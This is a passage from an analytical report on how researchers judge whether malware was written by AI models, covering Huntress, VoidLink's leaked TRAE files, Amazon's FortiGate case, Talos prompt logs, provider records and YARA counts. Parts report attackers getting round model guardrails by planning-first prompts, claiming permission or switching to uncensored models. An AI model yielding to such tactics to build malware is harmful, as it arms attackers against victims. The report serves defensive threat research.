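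The script's apparent purpose was to report on Active Directory users. A request for such a report sounds like routine office work, so the attacker may never have triggered any guardrails, and the Huntress case may show little about them.

### Placeholders and titles as evidence

Careful programmers also write tidy comments, so tidy comments don't distinguish a model's code from a careful person's very well. A placeholder left in by mistake is a value that the writer expected someone else to replace, so it suggests that the person using the script did not write that line.

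Check Point Research drew this distinction two months before the Slopoly report, in *KONNI Adopts AI to Generate PowerShell Backdoors* (2026). The paper examines a backdoor used by KONNI, a group linked to North Korea. The script opened with a clear description of what it did and had well-organised sections, but the researchers said that clean structure and comments were not enough to show AI origin. They gave more weight to the comment "your permanent project UUID" beside an identification number. A UUID is a long number used as a unique label. The comment marks where someone should put their own, which is odd in a program that an attacker wrote for personal use.

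KONNI had heavily obfuscated this backdoor, and TA547's script was also obfuscated, but analysts still found the comments after decoding both. Obfuscation removes comments if it rewrites the code, but not if it only encodes the whole file. Some signs of AI use may therefore last longer than Ramos-Beauchamp's forecast of better-hidden scripts suggests.

Placeholders can also come from code copied from the internet, though. Check Point Research notes that comments like KONNI's are common in tutorials as well as in AI-written scripts. Lindsay Kaye made a similar point in her November 2026 interview with Zorz. Malware has long contained example code from the internet, which analysts can often recognise by placeholder names such as "MyWindowClass". Kaye said such names suggest that the malware's author did not write the code, but may have copied it by hand or got it from an LLM. She listed them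 among the things that have not changed since AI arrived.

The placeholder in the Huntress script was "Server1.HR.local", according to Paganini. Huntress thinks it is an example name that the attacker forgot to replace. It looks like one, but it could also be the name of a real server on an earlier victim's network or the attacker's test network. Paganini notes that the script would have used this name only if its four other methods had all failed, so the attacker could have run the script many times without noticing the name.

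The title helps to choose between these explanations. "FULLY FIXED" implies that an earlier version did not work and someone had complained about it. Huntress infers that the attacker pasted error messages into a chat until the model produced a working script. The author of a tutorial would not normally know about one reader's errors. Someone helping on a forum might, and people who post scripts online often boast that they are "100% working". But a forum helper would be less likely to add five ways of finding a server and a formatted report.

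The title, the placeholder and the extra methods are strong evidence that a model wrote the script, stronger than X-Force's evidence for Slopoly. One long exchange with a chatbot could have produced all three, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Huntress could have tested the main alternative by searching public code and forums for the script's more distinctive lines. It says that the script had never existed before, but does not describe such a search.

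Kaye told Zorz that LLM code looks "planned out" and follows good design patterns, but warned that not all code with these features comes from a model. The Huntress script fits only half of that description. It is neatly divided into stages, but a script planned from the start would not have needed to be called fixed. An analyst who looked only for good design might miss a script that a model had patched repeatedly.

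X-Force reported no placeholders in Slopoly, but this is not evidence against AI authorship. A model would most likely leave placeholders for the settings, and the builder would have replaced them before the script reached the victim.

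## VoidLink: leaked project files showed how the malware was made

VoidLink is a framework for controlling infected Linux machines, especially cloud servers. Its developer left a folder open to the internet, and the files in it included plans, instructions and tool files left over from making the software. These files came to light after analysts had read the malware, so they can be used to check what the analysts concluded from the code alone. Such a check is rare, and Proofpoint, HP, Huntress and X-Force never found out whether they had judged their scripts correctly.

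### A first report that did not mention AI

Check Point Research published *Unveiling VoidLink* on 13 January 2026. Its researchers had found a few unfamiliar Linux programs the month before and thought they were far more advanced than typical Linux malware. VoidLink's implant, the part that runs on a victim's machine, could recognise five cloud providers, look for security products and act more cautiously where it found them. It came with 37 plugins for tasks such as stealing passwords and wiping logs, and with rootkits, which hide malware from the machine's administrators.

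The researchers described VoidLink's "developers", in the plural, as highly skilled in several programming languages and deeply knowledgeable about operating systems. They took the thorough documentation as a sign that someone meant to sell VoidLink. They didn't mention AI. CTech's *The long-awaited era of sophisticated AI-generated malware has likely begun* quotes the company as later admitting that it had first believed a well-resourced organisation was behind the malware.

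In hindsight, the report contained some weak clues that a model had written the malware. Of the 35 plugins it lists, 33 have names ending in "v3". One plugin, meant to exploit a well-known Linux flaw, would not have worked. But people also number their versions and ship broken code. The researchers wrongly inferred from the amount and quality of the work that a team had built it, which had been a reasonable inference when good software on this scale needed many people.

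### Sysdig suspects a model

Three days later, the cloud security company Sysdig put the probability of AI assistance at 70–80%. Sysdig's *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026) gives four reasons:

- The debug output, a form of logging, had exactly the same format in every module.
- Templates for decoy responses contained the placeholder name "John Doe", which Sysdig considers typical of the examples LLMs learn from.
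- Component names all had the same version suffix, "v3".
- Responses in JSON, a text format for structured data, looked like templates and covered every possible field.

The uniform debug output is probably the strongest of these signs. Programmers working on separate modules tend to word and format messages differently unless they share a logging function. "John Doe" is weaker evidence, because it was a stock name long before LLMs, and a decoy imitating an English-language service needs an English name.

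The version suffix has an ordinary explanation, since a developer might well label every plugin with the version of the interface it was written for. The interface through which plugins talk to the implant is one of Sysdig's examples, and it is itself called v3. Check Point's list supports this explanation because it includes a simple test plugin both with and without the suffix, as though the developer had updated it for a newer interface.

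All four traits can survive compilation, as log messages often do. So even if IBM is right that LLM use is much harder to spot in compiled malware, it may still be possible to spot.

But Sysdig had more to read than a compiled program usually provides. One of its five samples still had its debug symbols, the internal names that developers usually remove before release. Another contained about 700 kilobytes of readable source code, which the malware could compile on the victim's machine. VoidLink is therefore an easier test than most compiled malware.

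Sysdig also saw signs of a skilled person: precise technical comments in Chinese, detailed knowledge of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), practical experience of attacks, and the deliberate choice of Zig, an uncommon programming language. It thought a Chinese-speaking expert had most likely designed the framework and used AI for repetitive parts such as logging and templates.

Sysdig's judgement is a useful test only if it came before the leak was public. Sysdig's post is dated 16 January, four days before Check Point described the leaked files, and refers only to Check Point's first report. The Hacker News (2026), in its story about the leak, quoted Sysdig's four traits, said that Sysdig had published them late the previous week, and credited Sysdig with being the first to suggest that an LLM was used. Sysdig therefore can't have added the traits to its post after the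 leak became public.

### What the developer left on the server

Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) followed on 20 January. The developer had used TRAE SOLO, an AI agent that plans and writes code in the TRAE editor. The editor automatically saves helper files that contain much of the guidance a user gives the model. The developer had apparently copied these files to a server along with the source code and left the folder open.

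One helper file contained instructions in Chinese for the model to assess legal risks and not to write code or give technical details of attacks. It also pointed the model to a text file about C2 architecture and a small existing codebase. The first request was therefore for a design and a work plan, with the code to follow.

The researchers suspect that the developer was trying to get around the model's guardrails, but they accept that planning first may simply have been efficient. The document is still much better evidence about guardrails than Slopoly's variable names, because it records what the developer asked for. With Slopoly, X-Force could only guess at the request from the malware itself.

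The folder also held plans, designs, test reports and progress reports. The earliest plan, dated 27 November 2025, divided 20 weeks of work among a Core team writing in Zig, an Arsenal team writing in C and a Backend team writing in Go. Across all the documents, the schedule ran to more than 30 weeks. Check Point's researchers grew suspicious because they had seen new versions of VoidLink appear much faster than that. They concluded that the teams probably existed only in the model's plan and that one person had directed the work.

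According to a test report dated 4 December, VoidLink had more than 88,000 lines of code. The first plan was dated one week earlier, which works out to about 12,500 lines a day. File dates can be wrong, and anyone can change them, but someone had also uploaded a compiled copy to VirusTotal by then. VirusTotal keeps its own record of uploads, so a working version must have existed at about that time.

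The plans came with coding rules for details such as the header of each file. The source code followed these rules so closely that Check Point's researchers had little doubt it had been "written to those exact instructions".

TRAE's helper files are direct evidence that someone gave a model instructions for this project. The plans are less direct evidence, because Check Point attributes them to an LLM based on their high degree of structure, consistent formatting and extensive detail. X-Force used the same kind of reasoning about Slopoly's comments. The matching rules connect the code to the plans. A human programmer could also have followed those rules, but this is implausible because no one writes 12,500 lines a day by hand.

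Together, the files are strong evidence that a model wrote most of VoidLink. Check Point could not determine the exact share because it did not have the full conversation between the developer and the model, so it could not see how much the developer had corrected by hand.

### One week, two months or longer?

The speed of development is an important part of the evidence, but the well-known figure of one week should be treated with care. On 10 February, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, described an attacker using VoidLink. Talos knew of victims from September 2025 to January 2026, although Check Point had seen no real infections. To explain the difference, Talos assesses that the early victims had version 1.0, while the leaked documents describe version 2.0.

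If so, the developer took longer than a week to go from an idea to a working framework, and some of the 88,000 lines may have come from the earlier version. The instruction document mentions existing code, though Check Point thinks there was little of it and that the model rewrote it completely. Talos refers to a development time of around two months, but still thinks a small team would have struggled to build the framework that quickly without AI.

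The 30-week figure is also a poor measure of how long people would have taken, because it comes from a schedule that a model seems to have written for teams that probably never existed. In March, however, Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) said the project would normally have required 30 weeks of work by three teams, an estimate nobody had tested.

The claim that one person made VoidLink also became firmer. In January, Check Point said that one person had "likely" directed the work. The March digest says without qualification that a single developer built it. Talos, writing between the two, thought development seemed to be split into teams. The leaked files show more clearly that a model worked on VoidLink than how many people did.

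### Re-running the workflow

Check Point Research also tested whether the leaked plans could have produced the malware. It gave them to a model in the ordinary version of TRAE and told the model to build the framework one sprint at a time. A sprint is a short, fixed period of work that ends with something usable. For each sprint, the model had a feature list, the coding rules and conditions the finished code had to meet, and it wrote tests to check its work.

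The model began to produce code that resembled VoidLink in structure and content. This was a better experiment than the ones HP and BleepingComputer ran in 2024, because Check Point had the actual specification and didn't have to guess what the attacker might have asked for. The researchers noted that the choice of model still affected the quality and style of the code, but that detailed instructions reduced this variation.

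This showed that a model could have done the work in the way the files suggest, but it did not independently show that one had, since a human team given the same detailed plans might have written similar code. The researchers skipped the design stage because they already had the finished designs, and they gave no measure of how similar the two sets of code were.

If a detailed specification makes a model's output more uniform, some traits that analysts attribute to the model's habits may come from the instructions instead. VoidLink's consistent debug messages, for example, could have followed from its coding rules. A developer whose rules asked for terse messages and no comments might get malware with few of the usual signs of AI generation.

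### What analysts found in the code afterwards

Infosecurity Magazine's *VoidLink Malware Exhibits Multi-Cloud Capabilities and AI Code* dates the next detailed reading of the code, by the security company Ontinue, to 9 February. In *VoidLink*, Rhys Downing examined a compiled implant and found log messages that divided its start-up into numbered phases. The numbers went up to eight but skipped seven, and two different functions were labelled phase five.

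Downing attributes the faulty numbering to a model writing the functions in response to separate prompts, with nothing to keep the numbering consistent. X-Force suggested something similar about Slopoly's unused function. The numbering is a little more informative because it has both a missing step and a repeated one, but a person who removed one step and later added another could easily leave the same errors.

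Downing also cites detailed logging, formal status messages and long rows of equals signs, and argues that professional malware developers remove such material from a finished product. But VoidLink may not have been finished. Check Point had concluded in its first report that many of the samples were unfinished builds, and developers usually leave logging on while testing.

The file's hash also matches the Sysdig sample that contained readable source code. Sysdig quotes a comment from that code with a row of equals signs on each side, so some of the rows Downing found may be ordinary comments in the embedded source rather than text that survived compilation.

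Sysdig counted perfectly consistent formatting as a sign of AI, while Downing counted inconsistent numbering as one. Both could be right, because a model may keep to one format and still break a numbering sequence between sessions. But if analysts accept both consistency and inconsistency as evidence of AI, they will have trouble recognizing human-written code.

Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* had better material because the company had come across a separate collection of source code, compiled files and scripts for VoidLink's rootkits. Elastic attributed the collection to the same Chinese-speaking actor because the comments and cloud servers matched.

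The oldest rootkit began with a list of changes in five phases: security fixes, stealth, compatibility, stability and defence. Numbers in the code linked fixes to these phases. Elastic thinks each phase corresponds to a request in a long conversation with a model, such as one to improve stealth. A developer working through a colleague's review might also number fixes this way, but few would do it so thoroughly in a rootkit.

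Many of the comments explained things that any kernel programmer would know. One comment above a three-line XOR decryption loop read "XOR decryption" (XOR is a simple way of scrambling data). Researchers have found such redundant comments more often in model-written code. Other comments set out "Approach 2" and further alternatives after the first idea had failed. Elastic compares these to a model's reasoning left in its output. A frustrated programmer might also write them, so the redundant comments seem to be better evidence that a model wrote the code.

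Elastic also saw human involvement. The instructions for one script contained the addresses of real servers, someone had compiled the rootkits for particular versions of Linux, and ten successive versions of one component showed repeated testing and repair. The server addresses are good evidence that a person was actually using the code. The testing is less clear evidence, because a coding agent can compile a program, read the errors and try again by itself.

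Neither Ontinue's nor Elastic's reading was blind. Ontinue published almost three weeks after Check Point described the leaked files, and Elastic cites them. An analyst who already knows that a model was involved will find signs of one more easily and has less reason to look for other explanations. Elastic says its material independently corroborates Check Point's account. The source code does, since it came from a different place, but Elastic's judgement about who wrote it is not independent.

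The Chinese comments show how much such judgements can depend on what the analyst knows. Sysdig counted them as evidence of human expertise because they were precise and did not read like machine translation. Elastic had much of the same rootkit code and quotes one of the same comments, but took the comments' tutorial style as evidence that a model wrote them. Elastic's view is now easier to defend because the instruction document was in Chinese, and a model working in Chinese can write such comments without translating. Like the French names in HP's scripts, the language is evidence of who the user was, but it doesn't establish whether the user wrote the code.

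### Was the AI involvement invisible?

In the March digest, Check Point Research says AI's role in VoidLink was "invisible" until the developer's security mistake exposed it. That fairly describes Check Point's own experience, but Sysdig had already published its suspicion, based on the malware alone, that AI was involved, and it was right. The digest also says AI-assisted development is "not always obvious from the final product", which fits the facts better.

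Sysdig was right that a model was involved, but it seems to have underestimated how much the model did. It thought a person had supplied the architecture and security expertise, and AI had filled in the routine parts. The leaked files show the model turning the developer's general guidelines into an architecture, a plan and a rulebook. The model then probably wrote nearly all the code. The developer did supply a starting document on C2 architecture, so Sysdig was not entirely wrong about the design. Even with five samples and some source code, its analysts found it easier to detect a model than to estimate how much it had done.

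One correct call is also weak evidence of how reliable the method is. A team that gives a probability of 70–80% in ten cases should expect to be wrong in two or three, so a single success can't show whether the figure was well judged. The VoidLink case also can't show how often the same four traits would lead analysts to suspect AI involvement in code written entirely by people.

### Should analysts assume that AI was involved?

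Check Point's digest advises treating AI involvement as a "default working assumption", even when there are no visible signs of it. Its key findings give milder advice, which is to consider AI a possibility from the start. The difference matters because an analyst who follows the stronger advice assumes AI was involved before looking at the code.

There is a good case for the stronger version when the question is what an attacker can do. If Check Point had assumed in early January that the developer might have a coding agent, it would have been slower to conclude from the large codebase that a large organisation was behind it. Defenders who make this assumption will also expect new versions to arrive quickly, and being wrong does them little harm. The assumption is plausible because ordinary software developers moved to coding agents during 2025 and, according to the digest, criminals are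 adopting the same tools.

However, assuming AI involvement is a bad way to decide who wrote a particular piece of malware. An analyst who keeps the assumption even when there are no signs of AI can never find evidence against it. "AI involvement" could also mean anything from a few suggested lines to nearly a whole framework, so the assumption may be true of most malware without being very informative.

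VoidLink is also a narrow basis for a general rule. The same digest says that most of the AI use observed on criminal forums is still unstructured, with people asking a model for malware much as they would type a search, and that more capable attackers leave fewer traces there. Lindsay Kaye gave VoidLink as her example of fully AI-written malware, but told Zorz that she had not knowingly taken any apart in her current job. Such malware may be rare, or it may be common and hard to recognise, and assuming that AI was involved does not help to show which.

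The milder advice is therefore better for judging authorship. Analysts can stop treating polished code as proof of a big team without concluding that a model wrote it. X-Force's judgement that Slopoly was "likely" AI-generated should depend on the six traits it found in the script rather than on the default assumption.

### Slopoly without the project files

In its Slopoly report, IBM X-Force puts VoidLink in a second, more advanced stage of AI adoption and Hive0163 in an early phase. The evidence for VoidLink is also very different from the evidence for Slopoly.

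| Evidence | VoidLink | Slopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to a model | Key points, saved by TRAE | None |
| Plans and coding rules | Many, and the source code follows the rules | None |
| Coding tool | TRAE SOLO | Unknown |
| Speed of development | Dated files and a VirusTotal upload | Unknown |
| Different versions | Several implants and generations of rootkit | One copy described |
| Builder | Seen in the control panel | Not recovered |
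| Code traits | One reading before the leak, others after it | The only evidence of a model |

A single helper file from a coding tool, with instructions that matched the script, would be stronger evidence of AI generation than all six of Slopoly's traits together. Even a series of dated versions would help, because it could show whether the unused jitter function had once been in use. Evidence of fast development would probably not help much, because a competent programmer could quickly write a script as simple as Slopoly by hand. X-Force therefore could not have argued from speed, as one can with VoidLink's 88,000 lines of code.

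VoidLink also weakens one of X-Force's assumptions. X-Force considers it typical of AI-generated software that Slopoly was described as more advanced than it was. According to Check Point Research, solid evidence of AI-generated malware before VoidLink came mainly from inexperienced attackers or from malware that closely resembled existing public tools. Analysts who had seen only those cases could easily associate models with poor work. But VoidLink was good enough for experts to mistake it for the work of a skilled team. Since models can help produce malware of that quality, Slopoly's mediocrity should not count for much as evidence that a model wrote it.

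Check Point ended its January report by asking how many other sophisticated frameworks attackers had built with AI without leaving any artifacts. VoidLink shows that experienced researchers can at first fail to recognize AI-written malware, but one case isn't enough to estimate how common this is.

Relying on leaks for confirmation may also make code reading seem more reliable than it is on malware from careful developers. Researchers learned how VoidLink was made because its developer was careless with a server. A developer like that is probably also less likely to remove debug messages, placeholders and redundant comments from the code. The cases that leaks confirm will therefore tend to be the ones with the most visible signs of AI generation.

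Errors in the other direction are even harder to find, because a person whose code is wrongly attributed to a model has no reason to correct the analysts. A leak showing that someone had written a tidy, heavily commented backdoor by hand would be as useful for judging Slopoly as the VoidLink leak is.

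## Attackers' servers and prompt logs as evidence: Amazon and Cisco Talos

Amazon's threat intelligence team found that another attacker, like VoidLink's developer, had left working files on an open server that winter. This attacker was breaking into FortiGate firewalls, which are Fortinet devices that control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, the attacker got into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. TechCentral.ie (2026) covered the findings on 24 February, just over two weeks before IBM described Slopoly.

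The attacker was a Russian speaker or a small group of Russian speakers, probably after money. They tried commonly reused passwords on firewall login pages that the owners had left open to the internet with no second check, such as a code sent to a phone. Amazon saw no sign that they had exploited a flaw in the firewalls themselves.

The server held attack plans, data stolen from victims, and the attacker's tools with their source code, so Amazon could read the code and see how the attacker worked.

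### What the FortiGate attacker's code showed

One of the tools mapped a victim's network once the attacker was inside. It had versions in two programming languages, Go and Python, and AWS found "clear indicators of AI-assisted development" in its source code.

The best of these indicators is that comments only restated the names of the functions they described, which is better evidence than the "extensive comments" IBM reported. AWS also thought the tool had a simple design with too much effort spent on formatting. Huntress noticed something similar in the "fully fixed" script, though many programmers also like to format their output neatly.

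The other two indicators are harder to interpret. The tool read JSON data by searching for pieces of text, which can fail if the data arrive with different spacing. Go and Python both come with a proper JSON reader, and models use them routinely, so this looks at least as much like a beginner's shortcut as a sign of AI. The tool also contained compatibility shims, which are pieces of code that supply functions missing from older versions of a language. These functions were already built in, and the spaces for documenting the shims were empty. A model that learned from old code might write unnecessary shims, but so might a programmer who learned the language years ago.

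AWS adds that the tool failed in unusual situations, which it considers typical of AI-generated code that nobody has refined much. X-Force counted error handling as a sign that a model wrote Slopoly. The two observations are compatible, because a program can handle the errors its author expected and still fail on others. But together they make it hard to say what error handling in human-written malware should look like.

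### What the server added

AWS says the attack plans were AI-generated. The plans gave step-by-step instructions with time estimates and expected success rates, and cited academic research on AI agents that carry out attacks. AWS does not explain how it knows a model wrote them. It may have judged them partly by their style, as Check Point did with VoidLink's plans.

One of the attacker's requests to an AI service is better evidence. The attacker gave the service a full map of one victim's internal network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach machines they could not yet get into. Nobody could have learned of this request from the mapping tool's source code.

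AWS found that the attacker used models from at least two companies. The attacker used one as the main assistant for writing tools and planning attacks, and the other when stuck inside a particular network. AWS names neither. CyberInsider, citing an analysis on the blog Cyber and Ramen, names DeepSeek and Claude among the models that one of the attacker's programs consulted for attack plans. This doesn't show that either of them wrote the mapping tool. A program usually has to identify a model in order to consult it, but its code need not contain any trace of which model wrote it.

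Evidence from the server also showed that the attacker was less capable than the code alone could have suggested. AWS rated their skill as low to medium, although it says that so many different tools would normally suggest a well-resourced development team. Check Point had mistakenly inferred such a team behind VoidLink. The attacker's own notes recorded repeated failures against patched software and closed ports. When a plan did not match what they found, the attacker struggled to adapt and usually moved on to an easier victim.

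The code gave Amazon reason to think that a model had helped write the tools. The other files showed that the attacker relied on models throughout the operation and could do little without them. It is still unclear how much of the code a model wrote. AWS attributes the "entire toolkit" to AI-assisted development, but has not published a record of a model writing any part of it.

The case is a poor test of whether analysts can recognize AI-written code by reading it, because Amazon found the code and the plans together, so its analysts probably knew about the AI use when they examined the tool. The case is more useful as a source of example signs, because Amazon's came from an attacker who certainly used AI, whereas Lindsay Kaye's came from scripts that only looked AI-written. Of Amazon's four signs, only the redundant comments might also apply to Slopoly, and IBM doesn't say whether Slopoly's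 comments were redundant.

### How Talos obtained attackers' prompt logs

A prompt log is a file in which an AI tool stores its user's requests, often with the model's replies and the commands it ran. Tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini can leave these files on the computer where they run. In August 2026, Biasini and five colleagues at Cisco Talos described a collection of logs from attackers' machines.

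Biasini told Axios that the attackers had accidentally exposed the files online (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026), so Talos did not have to break into those machines.

Talos calls the collection "a significant corpus" but gives no total. It counts sessions for only some of the cases: five for a bulk-mail operation, 64 for a Portuguese-speaking tester of Brazilian websites, and two very long ones for a Chinese speaker, during which the model took more than 4,200 actions. Readers can't use the cases to estimate how common AI-written malware is, because Talos chose them to show a wide range of activity. Even a full count would help little, because the collection includes only people who used AI tools.

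### What the logs show about writing malware

Talos found attackers using AI models for software engineering, in some cases to write very sophisticated malicious code. Three of its cases are relevant to how analysts should interpret a script like Slopoly.

In one case, a French speaker built a program to steal passwords and access keys from websites with a known flaw. The target list had 9,180 machines, and the stolen files came from 54 of them. Talos recovered the finished tools and the attacker's standing instructions for an AI assistant, but no conversation with a model. The code contained duplicated sections, exaggerated claims about its abilities, and features that did not work as described.

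This supports X-Force's view that AI-generated malware tends to contain exaggerated claims, which is how it read the "polymorphic" comment. The argument is not circular, because the evidence that the French speaker used AI comes from outside the code. However, the attacker had started from exploit code that others had published, and without a record of a conversation with an AI, Talos could not show who or what had written the exaggerated parts.

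The second case shows why an attacker's use of AI doesn't prove that AI wrote their tools. A Turkish speaker had taken over file-sharing programs that had weak or default passwords and used them to mine cryptocurrency. The attacker's servers held many conversations in which a model repaired logins, changed code and scheduled tasks, but Talos found that these did not directly connect AI to the mining tools. The attacker may have written those tools by hand, copied them, or used a model in sessions that Talos did not recover.

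If investigators found Claude Code or Codex on a Hive0163 developer's machine, they would still need to connect it to Slopoly. The best evidence would be a record of a session in which a model produced the script, or a large part of it, before the attack. A match of a few common lines would not be enough, since many PowerShell programs contain them.

The third case, the bulk-mail operation, involved no malware, but it shows in detail how code grows when a person leaves most of the work to a model. The operator often described only the result they wanted, and when something broke, they asked the model to find out why. The model spent a substantial share of the sessions repairing damage from its own earlier changes. At one point, the operator asked it to reconstruct who had changed what and when.

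Code written this way could easily accumulate unused functions, which is how IBM explained Slopoly's Jitter function. The sessions make IBM's explanation more plausible, although Talos reports no unused functions in the mail system. The finished code would not show that the operator, who wrote little of it, understood bulk email well, supplied some of the main design ideas and often noticed when the model's results could not be right.

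### Guardrails and the quality of the result

The logs also bear on X-Force's claims about the model behind Slopoly. X-Force argued that any guardrails must have failed because the script's variable names showed malicious intent. Talos found that guardrails often did fail, usually after the attacker simply claimed to have permission, but it also recorded refusals. When one model would not help a Spanish-speaking attacker look for weaknesses in apps, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. A finished script doesn't show whether a model refused or the attacker switched to another. If an attacker changes models partway through a project, more than one model may have written the code.

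X-Force thought Slopoly's quality suggested a less advanced model. Talos's findings favour another explanation, because it concluded that attackers' skill largely determined how much they got out of AI. Novices got limited tools they could not improve, while experts got complex ones. Talos did not test different users with the same model and task, so it can't say how much of the difference came from skill.

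### Which attackers the logs miss

Everyone whose logs Talos obtained had made a security mistake, so attackers who lock down their servers or delete their files would not appear in the collection. People who use a chatbot in a web browser may also leave little evidence on their own computers.

An attacker who exposes files by mistake may still have limited what was logged. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, examined the files of a Chinese-speaking attacker. The attacker's AI agent had exposed the files by starting a file server in the wrong folder. Unit 42 found only ten entries for Claude Code, mostly connection tests and checks of the model. It found no chat logs for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, because the attacker had restricted the storage of responses.

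The attacker had given Codex full access to folders used for developing exploits, and some of the attacks linked to those folders had succeeded. Unit 42 called this notable but could not verify that the attacker had used Codex there. Investigators could see most of the attacker's workspace, but because the logs were missing, they did not know whether a particular model had written a given piece of code.

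Few of the surviving conversations are with American models, but that count could be misleading because the Codex logs are missing. The attacker may have hardly used American models, or may have used Codex heavily and kept no record.

### What an AI provider's records can add

The storage setting affected the attacker's computer, but not the logs that OpenAI keeps for its own safety systems. OpenAI told Unit 42 that it had refused requests that broke its rules and had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. A company that runs a model can therefore have evidence of an attacker's activity even if the attacker tried not to leave any.

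OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes a case from June 2025 in which a Russian-speaking attacker developed Windows malware and spread it through a fake copy of a popular gaming tool. The attacker signed up for ChatGPT with temporary email addresses and used each account for a single conversation about one small improvement to the code before abandoning it. OpenAI grouped the accounts together and linked them to the malware, some samples of which had appeared on VirusTotal. In the conversations, the attacker repeatedly asked for new features and for help with errors. These records support calling the malware "AI-assisted", a description that would not be well supported by the finished file alone. But OpenAI does not say how much of the final malware came from ChatGPT, and it can't see what the attacker wrote by hand or with another company's model.

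Account records can also show which model an attacker used, which X-Force could not determine for Slopoly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attacks from December 2025 to August 2026, and reports that the attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but not Fable or Mythos. For one Russian espionage group, it names the malware and describes how the group had AI agents rebuild any tool that security products detected. A security company could hardly have worked out the family of Claude models from reading one of those tools.

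*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over one year and found that 560 of them, about two-thirds, had used its models for malware development. The share may be different for all banned accounts, because the study included only those with enough detail to classify. Many of the 560 users may have asked for help but never used the result against anyone.

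An AI provider can see only how its own service is used. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a criminal group's Python script for exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Google did not believe that the group had used Google's own model, Gemini, but had "high confidence" that the group had used some AI model, which Google never identified. As X-Force did with Slopoly, Google based this judgment on the code. The script was full of tutorial-style documentation and included an invented severity score for the flaw. The score is an unusually good clue because no official score could yet exist for a flaw unknown to the software's maker, although a criminal might have made one up to impress partners.

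Outsiders also have to take most provider reports on trust, because the conversations stay private and the companies choose which cases to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic benefit from showing that they catch misuse, and they have little reason to publish cases where their suspicions were wrong.

### What would have settled the Slopoly question

Several kinds of evidence could have shown how Hive0163 made Slopoly, but most of them would be far from the victim's server.

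| Evidence | What it could show | Who would probably have it |
|---|---|---|
| A session in which a model wrote the script | That a model wrote it, and what a person changed | The developer |
| An AI company's account records | Which model, when, and what the attacker asked for | The provider |
| The builder and its template | Which parts the builder filled in or renamed | The attackers |
| Dated drafts | Whether the jitter function was ever in use, and possibly a human author | The developer |
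| The group's other PowerShell code | Whether heavy comments are the group's usual style | X-Force, at least in part |

The session record would be the most convincing evidence. It could even prove that the AI didn't write the script, by showing that a developer pasted it in already finished and asked only for comments.

Incident responders rarely see such records because they work for the victim. They can examine the victim's computers and network, but attackers normally write their tools elsewhere and send only the finished files. Responders also have no right to search the attackers' machines or an AI company's user accounts.

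OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes one exception, in which an attacker took over someone's server and used it as a base for attacks on others. The owner copied the attacker's working folder before cleaning the machine, and found that the attacker had been using Claude. Nothing in IBM's account suggests that Hive0163 developed software on its victim's server.

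While investigating the firewall campaign, AWS found a misconfigured server that held the Interlock group's tools, and called the exposure a "rare mistake". AWS does not mention Slopoly or any use of AI, but this is not good evidence that the group avoided AI. The attackers used the server to send tools to victims and collect files from them, and prompts and drafts would more likely be on a developer's own machine.

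AWS found from the server that the group had modified most of its scripts and programs for each target, so tools with the same function had different hashes. This makes it more plausible that the word "polymorphic" in Slopoly's comment referred to what the builder changed from copy to copy. But AWS does not describe the group's changes in detail, and even a new server address would change a file's hash.

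An AI provider could also search its records for Slopoly's unusual title, "Polymorphic C2 Persistence Client", and for any other distinctive lines in X-Force's redacted upload. A match from before the attack would be very strong evidence and would identify the model. Finding no match would mean much less, because the provider might have deleted the conversation, or Hive0163 might have used another company's model or one on its own computers. IBM does not mention asking any provider to search.

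X-Force could, without outside help, compare Slopoly with the PowerShell versions of Hive0163's main backdoor framework that it had already seen. If those had few comments and terse names, Slopoly would differ from the group's usual work, and the use of an AI model or a new developer would be a likely reason. If they had just as many comments as Slopoly, the group might usually write code that way, or it might have been using models for longer than X-Force realised.

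## Counting AI-written malware across many samples: Arctic Wolf and Unit 42

An analyst reading one script can compare it with the same group's other work and consider other explanations, but nobody can do this for thousands of files. To estimate how common AI-written malware is, a security company has to turn the signs an analyst looks for into rules a computer can apply. Arctic Wolf did this with YARA rules, which search files for patterns of text or bytes. Between February 2025 and February 2026, 22,331 files in several malware repositories matched its AI-focused rules.

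X-Force could call Slopoly "likely" AI-generated and give its reasons, but a YARA rule either matches a file or doesn't, so a count of matches doesn't record doubt about individual files. If a rule relies on an unreliable sign of AI authorship, it also repeats the same mistake in every file with that sign.

### What the rules matched

Arctic Wolf built its rules from features that it often saw in LLM output:

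- long or tutorial-style comments
- tasks broken into numbered steps
- section headers in the style of Markdown, the simple formatting that chatbots use
- emojis
- references to web pages, left over from a model's search

It also wrote rules for malware that contacts an AI service while running. The ten rules it lists account for 90% of the matches.

| What the rules look for | Share of matches | What a match says about who wrote the code |
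|---|---|---|
| Emojis in code (two rules) | 39% | Something, though people use emojis too |
| Various programs and scripts that resemble LLM output (four rules) | 26% | Unclear, because Arctic Wolf doesn't name the features |
| Calls to an AI service, or a stored key for one (two rules) | 15% | Very little |
| Leftover model text, such as disclaimers | 5% | A lot |
| Batch files with more comments than code | 5% | Something |

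Lindsay Kaye also told Zorz that she looks for emojis in comments and log messages. But most of the emoji matches came from batch files, a simple kind of Windows script, and hobbyists may add emojis to their scripts for fun. The rules for AI services detect what a program does, and a person can easily write a program that sends questions to a chatbot.

The rule for heavy comments could also match malware written by a person. The 2014 remote access trojan, which had more lines of comments than code, would have matched if its author had written it as a batch file.

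Slopoly might not have matched any of these rules. IBM reports no emojis or leftover model text in it, and the comment rule covers batch files, not PowerShell. The only listed rule specifically for PowerShell detects scripts in the style of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, and produced 1% of the matches.

### Why a stray citation is better evidence than a tidy comment

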